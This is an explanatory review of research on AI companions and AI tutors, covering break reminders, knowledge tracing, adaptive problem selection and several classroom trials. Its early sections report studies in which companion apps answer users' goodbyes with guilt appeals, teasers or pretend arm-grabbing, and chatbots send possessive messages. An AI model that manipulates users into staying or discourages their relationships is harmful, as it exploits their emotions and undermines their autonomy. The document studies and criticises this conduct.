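An ending can also hurt, depending on how it happens. Children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchis, small digital pets, died of neglect. But some of the pets grew up, found a partner and moved out. Knox and colleagues suggest that similarly happy endings could be designed for companions, although users attached to them might object strongly to losing them.

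Another trait is high attachment anxiety, which shows up as needy or jealous messages. Language models learn from text that includes many jealous lovers, and training that rewards engagement can favour possessive replies. Designers may also make a character insecure so that it seems believable, and some users choose insecure characters on purpose. One Replika user reported that the chatbot had repeatedly told him it would prefer that he date nobody else. Users may skip evenings with friends to avoid such reactions, or wear themselves out giving reassurance, and teenagers may come to think that such behaviour is normal in love. Knox and colleagues would have the companion wish the user a good time when he mentions an evening out.

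A warm companion can be profitable even if it doesn't act jealous. In a field experiment on a working AI platform, *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) found that a relational persona increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Many users say goodbye to a companion before they close the app, which tells the system when they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond to these goodbyes. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read the companions' replies and classified the manipulative ones.

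PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of the farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, so a companion can evidently work without such replies. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, which suggests they are part of the apps' ordinary behaviour and don't depend on a long relationship.

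To measure how manipulative farewells affect people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either a manipulative reply or a neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

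| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
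| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In another experiment, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

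Competition may push companies to drop the clinging and coercive replies, because people who read them were much more inclined to quit. It probably won't push companies to drop the hint, which kept people longest and made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral farewell did. People stayed less than two extra minutes on average, and they were paid participants who were new to the chatbot, so the experiments can't show whether such replies lead to compulsive use. They do show that people can spend more time in the app without enjoying it more.

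### Breaks, endings and reminders

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence* quotes one that appears during long sessions: "is this a good time for a break?"

The best evidence on breaks comes from a much more drastic intervention. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard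 deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. The break had no significant effect on working time or general well-being.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and practical questions, and only 3.2% of conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues for help they would usually get from AI. Even a general assistant could therefore sometimes suggest asking a friend or colleague. But participants knew they were taking a break, which may have influenced their answers. The trial also doesn't show that a dismissible message would have the same effect as two weeks without access.

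The trial also raises a doubt about triggering reminders by session length. People who had owned a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but those who used it for more hours a day did not. Shorter limits may still be useful. The American Psychiatric Association's *Taki a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots* describes a study in which people who cut social media to 30 minutes a day did nearly as well as people who gave it up. However, a companion may be harder to ration than a news feed.

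Some laws require a different kind of reminder, telling users they are talking to a machine. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius, quoted in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, warns that this could make isolated people feel even more alone. They usually already know the companion isn't human, and the reminder takes away some of their comfort without giving them anyone else to talk to.

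A planned ending may be less intrusive than an interruption. Noora's users had a set number of exchanges to complete each day. A companion could similarly end the evening's work with a plain goodbye once the man has written to his colleague. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, participants left within about 16 seconds of a friendly farewell, so ending a conversation doesn't seem to require any special technique.

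### Is it paternalistic to push people to improve?

A man who comes home tired may want to write a detective story with a chatbot, or read something kind before he goes to sleep. Adults don't normally have to justify an evening by what they learned from it. A companion that turns every complaint into an exercise would be tiresome, and it would impose its developers' idea of a good social life on people who may be content with few friends. Self-determination theory supports this objection, because even pressure to improve can undermine a person's sense of autonomy.

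Companions don't clearly do more harm than other pastimes, which weakens the case for interfering. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on social health or loneliness compared with the games. Four weeks after the trial, the games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Yet few people would demand that a word-game app encourage its users to meet others in person.

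The objection is much weaker if users set the goals. If the man tells the companion in his first week that he wants to know three people by spring, it serves his own goal by asking about the climbing club. He should be able to change or drop the goal, and to take an evening off without explaining himself. Someone who wants only stories can decline to set a goal.

Consent to being challenged is harder to get, because what people want in the moment may differ from what they want for themselves overall. Knox and colleagues give the example of offering a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave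 the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that letting people choose a style probably won't protect them from sycophancy.

But participants said which conversation they would like to continue after three exchanges with each chatbot. They might answer differently if asked how they would like a companion to treat them over the next year. A developer could ask this during setup, explain what being challenged would involve, and ask again every month or so. Nobody knows how many users would agree to be challenged, or how many would turn the challenges off the first time one upset them.

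The objection also doesn't justify manipulative farewells. Someone who says goodbye has already chosen to leave, and a companion that lets them go isn't imposing any idea of self-improvement. Developers can therefore remove guilt appeals and hints at untold secrets for everyone, and let users turn on rehearsals, disagreement and follow-up questions if they want them.

Minors have a weaker claim than adults to be left alone with their choices, since adults already limit what they can buy, sign and gamble on. It seems reasonable for minors' companions to end conversations regularly and encourage time with friends and family by default, and to leave out romantic or possessive characters. Some teenagers might welcome this, as Drexel University (2026) reports that teenagers worry their attachments to companions are becoming unhealthy and affecting their offline lives. For users in general, JCOTS's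 *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, recommends protecting privacy by default and offering options that suit different preferences. Stricter defaults for minors are compatible with that if a company can identify minors without collecting more information about all its users.

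## How does a tutor find and keep the right difficulty?

A tutor, unlike a companion, can mark its user's work right or wrong. To keep the algebra student's problems at the right difficulty, it repeatedly estimates her knowledge state, meaning what she has mastered so far, and then chooses her next problem. Either the estimate or the rule for choosing problems can be bad even when the other is good.

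### Estimating what a student knows

The standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson developed in *Knowledge tracing* (1994) from an earlier proposal by the psychologist Richard Atkinson. It divides a subject into small skills, such as factoring a quadratic whose x² coefficient isn't 1, and treats each skill as either learned or not learned. The tutor can't observe which, so it estimates the probability that the student has learned the skill and revises that estimate after every answer. The calculation uses four numbers. Suppose they have these values for the student's factoring.

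| Number | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mastery (L) | Chance that she has already learned the skill | 0.40 |
| Slip (S) | Chance of a wrong answer although she has learned it | 0.10 |
| Guess (G) | Chance of a correct answer although she hasn't | 0.20 |
| Learning rate (T) | Chance that she learns it by working on one problem | 0.15 |

Imagine 100 students like her. Forty have learned the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. Of the other 60, 12 guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 correct answers come from students who have learned the skill, and if she answers correctly, the estimate rises to

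L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G] = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

If she answers wrongly, the same reasoning applies to the 52 wrong answers. Only four of those are slips by students who have learned the skill, so the estimate falls to

LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)] = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 0.08.

The tutor then allows for the chance that she learned something from the problem itself. If P is the result of the first calculation, the new estimate is

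P + (1 − P)T.

This raises 0.75 to 0.79 after a correct answer, and 0.08 to 0.22 after a wrong one.

Two correct answers in a row bring the estimate to 0.95, and two wrong ones bring it to 0.18. One of each gives 0.62 if the correct answer came second and 0.42 if it came first, because the later answer is better evidence of what she can do now. The estimate never reaches zero, since the last step adds a chance of learning after every attempt. With these values, it would settle at about 0.17 for a student who got every problem wrong. *BEAGLE* (2026) uses the same equations to control a simulated student (a language model that plays a learner) and gives a similar limit of about 0.27 for its own values.

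### Practising until mastery

The simplest way to choose problems is to keep giving the student problems on one skill until the estimate passes a threshold. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes tutors for programming and school mathematics that used a threshold of 0.95. The student in the example above would reach it with two correct answers, although a student who hadn't learned the skill would guess correctly twice in a row about once in 25 tries. *BEAGLE* counts a skill as mastered at 0.70, which the example student would reach with one correct answer.

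In one study, 25 students used a tutor for the programming language Lisp until they had passed the threshold on every skill. This took 38 required problems and an average of 29 extra ones. On tests, 56% of these students got at least 90% right, compared with 24% of a group of 21 who did only the required problems. Much of the difference may come from the extra practice rather than from which problems the tutor chose.

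Schools can't always give students that much time, so the mathematics tutors moved students on after a maximum number of problems. At a high school in Pittsburgh, on average, only 18% of students had mastered all the skills in a section when they left it.

The estimates also tended to be too high. Knowledge tracing predicted that the 25 Lisp students would get about 90% of the test exercises right, and they got 83%. The gap apparently arose because some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. Its screen showed a bar for each skill, with a tick once the student had mastered it, so a student could pick a command simply because it had no tick yet. Follow-up studies found no sign that forgetting or a loss of motivation explained the gap. The overestimate was largest for students with the weakest factual knowledge of the language. A tutor can therefore overestimate unaided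 performance even if it marks every answer correctly.

### What right-or-wrong evidence misses

Suppose the algebra student factors 2x² + 7x + 3 as (2x + 3)(x + 1). She has the right form but has swapped the 1 and the 3. Knowledge tracing treats her answer the same as a blank one. According to the teaching guide *KT Learning Lab 1*, it also considers only the first attempt at each problem and usually counts a request for help as an error. A student who asks for a hint to check a correct idea would then be marked down as much as one who has no idea.

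*A Hierarchical Probabilistic Framework for Incremental Knowledge Tracing in Classroom Settings* (2025) presents a method that links related skills, so that a student's success at one also raises the estimate of their ability in others. This helps when a tutor has seen only a few answers, but the method still can't use partial credit or open-ended responses.

Standard knowledge tracing also doesn't account for forgetting. If a student reaches 0.95 in March and then does no algebra until September, the estimate is still 0.95. *Frac-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny* (2026) notes that this conflicts with evidence that learning depends on elapsed time, repetition and spacing. Researchers have added forgetting in many ways, and they have trained neural networks that predict students' next answers more accurately. But these networks don't produce an estimate that a teacher can read, such as "0.22 for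 factoring". *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) describes this as their main drawback and reports that tutoring systems still use the older method. It also warns that researchers usually add forgetting because it improves a model's fit, without testing whether the data are sufficient to estimate how fast a student forgets.

### How often should a student succeed?

Even with a perfect estimate, a tutor would still need to know how hard the next problem should be. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) show mathematically that learning is fastest when the learner gets about 85% of the answers right. Their derivation is for tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right.

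In their model, Δ is the strength of the evidence, so a small Δ means a hard problem. The learner's skill is β, the precision with which she perceives that evidence. Random noise blurs what she perceives, and she makes an error when the noise outweighs the evidence. She learns by gradient descent, which means making small adjustments in whichever direction reduces her errors fastest. If the noise follows a bell curve, the speed at which she improves is proportional to

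Δ × p(βΔ),

where p is the height of the curve. On very hard problems, Δ is close to zero, so she improves slowly. On very easy ones, p is close to zero, because she makes so few errors that greater precision would hardly reduce them. The product is largest when βΔ = 1. At that point she makes errors 15.87% of the time, which gives a success rate of about 84%.

A tutor wouldn't have to hit this target exactly. The same formula gives 97% of the maximum speed at a success rate of 80%, and 93% at a success rate of 90%. But at a success rate of 60%, the speed falls to about 40% of the maximum.

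The model is a stronger argument for continually adjusting the difficulty than for aiming at a particular success rate. If problems get harder as the learner improves, so that her success rate stays constant, her precision grows with the square root of practice time. If the difficulty stays the same, her precision eventually grows much more slowly, at about the square root of the logarithm of practice time.

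The 85% figure depends on narrow conditions. With two other types of noise, the best success rates are 82% and 75%. Some learners have no best success rate. For example, a learner with a perfect memory who combined all the evidence by Bayes' rule would learn the same amount from a set of examples in any order. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the rule in computer simulations of two neural networks and of a model of how monkeys learn the dot task, but they didn't test it on people.

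The rule became popular without these conditions. The University of Arizona announced the result under the title *Learning is Optimized When We Fail 15% of the Time*, which omits them. But according to Medical Xpress (2019), Wilson would not go so far as to say that students should aim for a B average, because his team had studied only simple tasks with clear right and wrong answers.

Wilson's 85% optimum doesn't transfer directly to algebra. When a question has two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, so a learner could score 85% by knowing 70% of the answers and guessing the rest. A student who has to write out the factors of a quadratic can rarely guess them. A success rate also doesn't show what made the problems difficult. In Rohrer and Taylor's experiment, students who practised one kind of solid at a time had a success rate close to Wilson's optimum during practice, but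 they learned far less than students who practised the different kinds mixed together.

### A tutor that uses code edits and conversations

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for Python programming that uses richer evidence than whether an answer is right. Students watch a lecture and then solve problems at four levels of difficulty, with a chatbot available for questions. They can submit as many attempts as they like but must solve each problem before moving on. Right-or-wrong marking is almost useless here because everyone succeeds eventually and hardly anyone succeeds on the first attempt, when a missing bracket is enough to make a program fail.

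The tutor uses the number of attempts a student needs. Some students resubmit after changing only a space or a variable name, so a language model reads the submissions in order and counts only those that change what the program does or how it does it. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' results, while the count of all submissions explained 8%.

The knowledge state is continuous, so a student can be anywhere between a beginner's level and her own best. Three parameters describe her. The first, c₁, is how far she has to go at the start of a module, and the second, c₂, is the effort she will still need once she has mastered it. The third, τ, is how fast she learns. Her expected effort E is the number of meaningful attempts she would need on a standard task. It starts at c₁ + c₂ and falls towards c₂ as she practises. After a problem of difficulty a, from 0 for easy to 3 for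 very hard, it becomes

c₂ + (E − c₂) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a)).

Suppose c₁ is 4, c₂ is 1 and τ is 0.2. The student starts at 5 attempts. An easy problem would bring her down to 4.1, and a very hard one to 2.7. Under this formula, harder problems always teach more, even when a problem is so hard that she doesn't know where to begin.

#### Finding the student's parameters

The tutor estimates the three parameters with a particle filter. This method keeps a set of candidate students, taken here from the records of earlier learners, and gives more weight to those whose predicted behaviour matches the real student's.

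Suppose two candidates both have c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 1, but one learns slowly (τ = 0.2) and the other learns fast (τ = 0.5). Each starts with a weight of 50%. For an easy first problem, the model predicts about 3.7 meaningful attempts by the slow learner and 2.9 by the fast one. The fast candidate's weight rises to 58% if the real student needs two attempts and drops to 28% if she needs seven. One problem is weak evidence of how fast she learns, but the homework for a module typically includes 15.

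The student's conversations with the chatbot play a smaller part. A language model scores their quality from 1 to 10, with higher scores for seeking explanations and lower ones for seeking answers. Together with other records from earlier modules, this score helps set the starting weights for the next module, but it doesn't change them during that module. Features from language models improved the starting estimate. With them, the prediction correctly ranked a fast learner above a slow one 72% of the time, compared with 64% without them.

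#### Choosing the next problem

To choose a difficulty, the tutor runs 50 simulations of the next ten problems for each of the four levels, each starting with a problem at that level. It picks the level with the best average score, waits for the student to solve the problem, updates the weights and plans again.

The score in these simulations measures agreement with a schedule that Chung and colleagues wrote, so it reflects learning only indirectly. Under this schedule, a student gets easy problems until she has closed 40% of the gap between her starting effort and her eventual effort, medium problems until she has closed 60%, hard ones until 80%, and very hard ones after that. The fast learner in the example would move to medium problems after one easy problem, and the slow learner after three. The researchers designed the schedule to keep students in the zone of proximal development, but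 they set the percentages by hand from pilot data and didn't test other values in the trial.

Much of the system's complexity may also be unnecessary. In simulations, the full system averaged 0.942 out of 1 for following the schedule, compared with 0.935 without the features from language models and 0.931 when it planned only one problem ahead. A fixed sequence averaged 0.578. A version of knowledge tracing scored 0.673 and never moved the slow learners beyond easy problems, although it was limited by a crude cut-off at five attempts. The simulations tested the methods on data from only ten students and assumed that the researchers' model of learning was correct. They show that simpler versions can follow this schedule nearly as well, but they don't show that the schedule is right.

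### The trial in ten Taipei high schools

Chung and colleagues tested the tutor in a five-month Python course that began in early 2025 and enrolled 1,047 students from ten high schools. The researchers randomly assigned each student to problems chosen by the algorithm or to a fixed sequence that went from easy to hard within each module. Both groups had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which had instructions to withhold answers until students had made an effort. Students in both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. At the end of the course, they took a two-hour handwritten exam without digital devices, so the trial measured unaided performance.

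The main analysis covers 770 students. Following their preregistered plan, the researchers excluded 94 students who had no exam result and 29 whom staff had flagged for cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students on a shortened course, because technical delays had kept the algorithm off for about half of it. The two groups lost almost the same share of students, 26.7% and 26.2%.

| Students | Gain from the adaptive sequence, in standard deviations |
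|---|---|
| All 770 | 0.150 |
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 |
| Students with Python experience | 0.008 |
| Less selective schools | 0.173 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 |
| All students, with the final-year students added back | 0.114 |

The main result has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The estimated gain is about 3.5 points on a 100-point exam, on which students with the fixed sequence averaged about 32. With the final-year students included, the gain is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving them out was reasonable because the algorithm could hardly help students who weren't yet using it, but the result doesn't hold for every reasonable choice of sample.

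A fixed sequence may suit the typical student but fail to allow for how differently beginners progress, which would explain the gain for beginners. However, the difference between beginners and experienced students narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference between the two kinds of school fell well short of it, so the trial suggests but doesn't establish who benefits most.

The researchers also randomly varied how the chatbot taught. One version encouraged students to discover ideas for themselves, another drilled them, and a third acted as a study companion. They found no meaningful difference in exam results between these styles, though a small one is still possible. The choice of problems, by contrast, had a detectable effect.

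Earlier trials are a reason for caution about the Taipei result. Chung and colleagues list 31 comparisons of adaptive teaching systems with an alternative, and 12 found no significant effect. Three of the 12 compared adaptive selection with problems in ascending order of difficulty, much as the Taipei trial did. But they had only 73, 92 and 212 students, too few to reliably detect a gain of 0.15 standard deviations. The Taipei result could therefore still be correct, but it needs repeating.

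### Is the gain worth months of schooling?

Chung and colleagues also estimate that the gain equals roughly six to nine months of extra schooling. They use a World Bank framework in which students in high-performing school systems improve by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. Dividing the gain of 0.15 by 0.30 gives half a year, and dividing it by 0.20 gives three quarters of a year.

The division is correct, but the comparison is doubtful. The yearly figures describe skills that students build over many years of school, whereas a beginner can learn a lot of Python in one term. A year of Python lessons would probably raise a beginner's score on this exam by much more than 0.30 standard deviations, so a gain of 0.15 would be equal to far less than six months of lessons. The claim is also surprising because the course lasted only five months and only the choice of practice problems differed.

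The researchers have been more cautious in interviews. Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and her colleague Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that it was hard to do precisely. The gain is easier to judge as a change in rank. It would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile, a modest improvement but worthwhile if it needs no extra teaching.

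### Why did the students learn more?

The two groups completed nearly the same number of problems, so the adaptive group didn't do better by getting through more of them. Its students spent longer on each one. The Hechinger Report puts the difference at about three minutes and says they practiced for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the other group. They also made more attempts, and their conversations with the chatbot scored higher for quality, meaning they asked more for explanations and less for answers.

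Chung and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. The additional time statistically accounted for essentially the whole gain in exam scores. When they analysed attempts instead, these accounted for nearly all of it.

But the researchers randomly assigned the sequence of problems, not the time students spent on them. A student who enjoys programming may practise longer and also do better in the exam for other reasons, such as reading about Python in her free time. This would make practice time look more important than it is. Chung and colleagues therefore don't claim that the extra time caused the gain. They calculate that a moderate hidden influence of this kind would be enough to remove the link.

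The adaptive group may also have practiced longer simply because it got harder problems on average. If so, a fixed sequence of harder problems might have worked just as well. Chung and colleagues doubt this because of their pilot study, in which some students received problems of random difficulty. In the pilot, harder problems had no significant effect overall and appeared to help only students who already knew some Python, whereas beginners gained most in the main trial. This is reasonable evidence that harder problems aren't the full explanation, but it comes from only 28 students.

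A stronger test would add a third group, in which each student receives the sequence that the algorithm chose for another student. These students would get the same mix of difficulties, but it wouldn't be matched to their own progress. If they did worse than the adaptive group, the matching itself would have helped, and if they did equally well, the benefit would have come from harder problems.

The gain required extra practice from students, though Chung and colleagues emphasise that it took no more instruction time or work from teachers. By The Hechinger Report's figures, the adaptive group practised for at least five more hours over the ten modules. The trial can't show whether students with the fixed sequence would have caught up if they had spent those hours on additional problems.

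Not every student would have put in the hours. The participants had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and many were highly motivated and had well-educated parents. A student who is behind and has no certificate to work for might give up when the problems get harder.

For these volunteers, more time on the platform went with more learning. The Taipei researchers had tested the students on paper, so they could tell that longer use had not come at the expense of learning. Minutes of use alone couldn't have shown this, since players of the online maths game stayed longest with the easiest sums.

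## When does a tutor's help replace the student's effort?

A problem of the right difficulty teaches little if the tutor solves it. Suppose the algebra student gets stuck factoring 2x² + 7x + 3. If the tutor only tells her to try again, she may guess for ten minutes and give up. If it prints (2x + 1)(x + 3), she can copy the answer without learning why the 1 and the 3 go where they do. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who develop tutoring software, named this tradeoff the assistance dilemma in 2007. Giving students information spares them pointless floundering, but it can also replace the work that teaches them.

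No fixed amount of help suits every student. A full solution may be useful to a student who has never seen a particular type of equation, because she can study it before trying one herself. The same solution is wasted on a student who was one step from finding it. The tutor also can't control how students use its help. One student reads a hint and returns to the equation, while another searches the hint for an answer to type in.

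### Clicking through hints

Students found ways to avoid the work long before chatbots existed. Older tutoring programs often gave a series of hints that started with a reminder and ended with an exact instruction. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students who click through the early hints too fast to read them, then follow the last one. Others type 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts a number. Baker, Corbett and colleagues call such behaviour "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. Students who do this break no rule, but they get through the lesson without thinking about the material.

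In a 2004 study, two observers watched 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 use a tutor for drawing scatterplots. They watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, out of the corner of an eye, and noted what the pupil was doing. They saw 24% of the pupils gaming the tutor at least once, although gaming took up only 3% of the time. Pupils who gamed more often scored lower on the test afterwards. The correlation was −0.38, about as strong as the one between pupils' prior knowledge and their test scores (0.32). Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time, but its correlation with test scores was weaker (−0.19) and not statistically significant. This suggests that lost time alone doesn't explain why pupils who gamed more scored lower.

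Gaming may partly be a symptom of not understanding the lesson. The eight pupils who gamed most scored 44% on the final test, compared with 78% for pupils never seen gaming. But the heavy gamers had also started far behind, at 8% against 49%. Baker and colleagues therefore compared them with 24 pupils who had started equally low but never gamed, and who scored 68% on the final test. The gap is large, but with only eight heavy gamers it could be due to chance.

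A tutor that simply locks its hints could leave such pupils with no way forward. Redesigns of this kind have usually reduced gaming without consistently improving learning. Other students don't ask for a hint even after several errors, so a tutor that waits for requests won't help them either.

### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

A student using a chatbot can ask for the answer without clicking through anything. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how this affects learning in a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

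The trial covered four 90-minute mathematics lessons in autumn 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with more careful instructions.

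The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes the instructions for both GPT Base and GPT Tutor. GPT Base was told to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor also received the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. It was told to ask what the student had tried, give as little information as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution.

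The table adds the estimated effects to the average scores of the classes that had only books and notes.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. The plausible range for its effect on the exam is from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so it may have produced a small gain, but not one close to the gain in practice. Students who scored 65 with the tutor scored 32 without it later in the same lesson.

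Bastani and colleagues think that students used GPT Base as a crutch. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message ten times for each practice problem, only 51% of the replies were correct. Students did worse in practice on the problems that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to spot, lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, so they were probably copying without checking. The reasoning errors had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, where students should have repeated them if they had studied and believed the faulty reasoning. Newer models make far fewer such errors, which makes copying more rewarding.

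The students misjudged how much the tutors had helped them. GPT Base users didn't think they had learned less than other students, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they hadn't. GPT Tutor users also sent more messages than GPT Base users and spent 13% more time with their tutor. A company that judged GPT Tutor by practice scores, time spent, messages or students' opinions would have concluded that it taught students a lot.

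The trial can't show which safeguard prevented the harm. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students, and no class used a version with only one of these safeguards.

### Three right answers in a row

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) started from the idea that students need a reason to use help to understand the material. If a student has to solve the next equation herself before she can move on, getting the answer to the current one doesn't help her much. They tested this in March 2026 with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee.

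The pupils spent one lesson on NUMI, a practice program the researchers had built for the trial. Everyone had instructional videos, practice questions, immediate marking and worked solutions. The program randomly gave half the pupils an AI tutor as well. Separately, it required half of all the pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on to the next part. It also assigned each pupil one of two topics. A test about a week later covered both topics, so the researchers could compare results on practised and unpractised material.

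The AI tutor helped at three moments. Before a first attempt, a pupil could ask how to begin, and the tutor offered two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a plausible misconception. The button for this then disappeared until she had attempted two more questions. After a wrong answer, the tutor named the likely mistake and went through the solution with her, asking a short question at each step. While reading a worked solution, she could also select any step and ask for the idea behind it. Pupils without the AI saw only the worked solution after a mistake.

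The next table shows results for the four groups, calculated from the trial's estimates. The first three rows cover the first of two exercises, which almost every pupil attempted.

| Outcome | Neither | AI only | Rule only | AI and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions completed | 5.2 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Minutes spent | 9.0 | 10.6 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Pupils with three right in a row | 30% | 28% | 58% | 57% |
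| Practised questions right a week later (both exercises) | 39% | 37% | 37% | 39% |

#### What the rule did

Without the AI, the rule raised the share of pupils who got three questions in a row right by 28.7 percentage points, but it produced no detectable gain a week later. Pupils under the rule completed 4.6 more questions on average but got only 1.2 more right, which means much of the extra practice produced wrong answers.

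A streak can appear without any learning. If a pupil has an even chance of getting each question right and never improves, her chance of three right answers in a row is 25% over five questions and 51% over ten. Real pupils differ from each other and some of them do improve, so this isn't a model of the trial. But doubling the number of questions could by itself produce a rise about as large as the one in the table. A program's designers could therefore be wrong to treat the streak as proof of mastery, or the higher completion rate as proof that their rule worked.

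#### What the AI did

The AI made pupils slower and more accurate. Under the rule, pupils who had just made a mistake got the next attempt right 40% of the time with the AI and 32% without it. Pupils with the AI needed about 2.2 further attempts to reach a correct answer, compared with 3.2 for the others. But they took 8.2 minutes to get there instead of 5.3, because the tutor was leading them through the solution while the others were already trying again.

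This comparison is less reliable than the ones in the table. Pupils with the AI made fewer mistakes to begin with, so those who did make one may have been weaker, or have faced harder questions, than pupils who made one without the AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues also estimate that the button for getting started accounts for most of the advantage after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second question, the advantage was 9.4 points, and 5.9 points remained under their least favourable assumption about the button's influence. The conversation after a mistake therefore seems to have helped, apart from any effect of the button.

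A week later, 40.2% of the pupils who had both the AI and the rule correctly answered the question on their first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had only the rule. The gain of about three points is only marginally significant (p = 0.065). On the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, the two groups did almost equally well, as one would expect if the AI had helped pupils learn and not just made them better at tests. The gain is also not trivial compared with the effect of practice itself, since pupils with neither the AI nor the rule did only 4.3 points better on the first-exercise question they had practised than on the one they hadn't.

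Across both practised exercises, however, pupils with the AI and the rule did no better than pupils with neither (bottom row of the table). This is probably partly because many of them ran out of time. Only 56% of pupils under the rule attempted the second exercise, compared with 78% of the others. That is still a drawback of the design, because lesson time is limited. The trial gives some evidence that an AI tutor improves practice under a strict rule, but none that the combination works better than letting pupils work through ordinary software at their own pace.

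The benefit might be larger in better conditions. The AI raised scores by 5.9 points on the harder topics and not at all on the easier ones. That makes sense if help matters most when pupils are stuck, but the difference could still be due to chance. NUMI was also slow on some days, which would have held back the pupils who were chatting with a tutor more than the others. The study covered a single lesson and used a four-question test, so its results don't show what a term of such practice would do.

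### Trials in which an AI tutor raised scores

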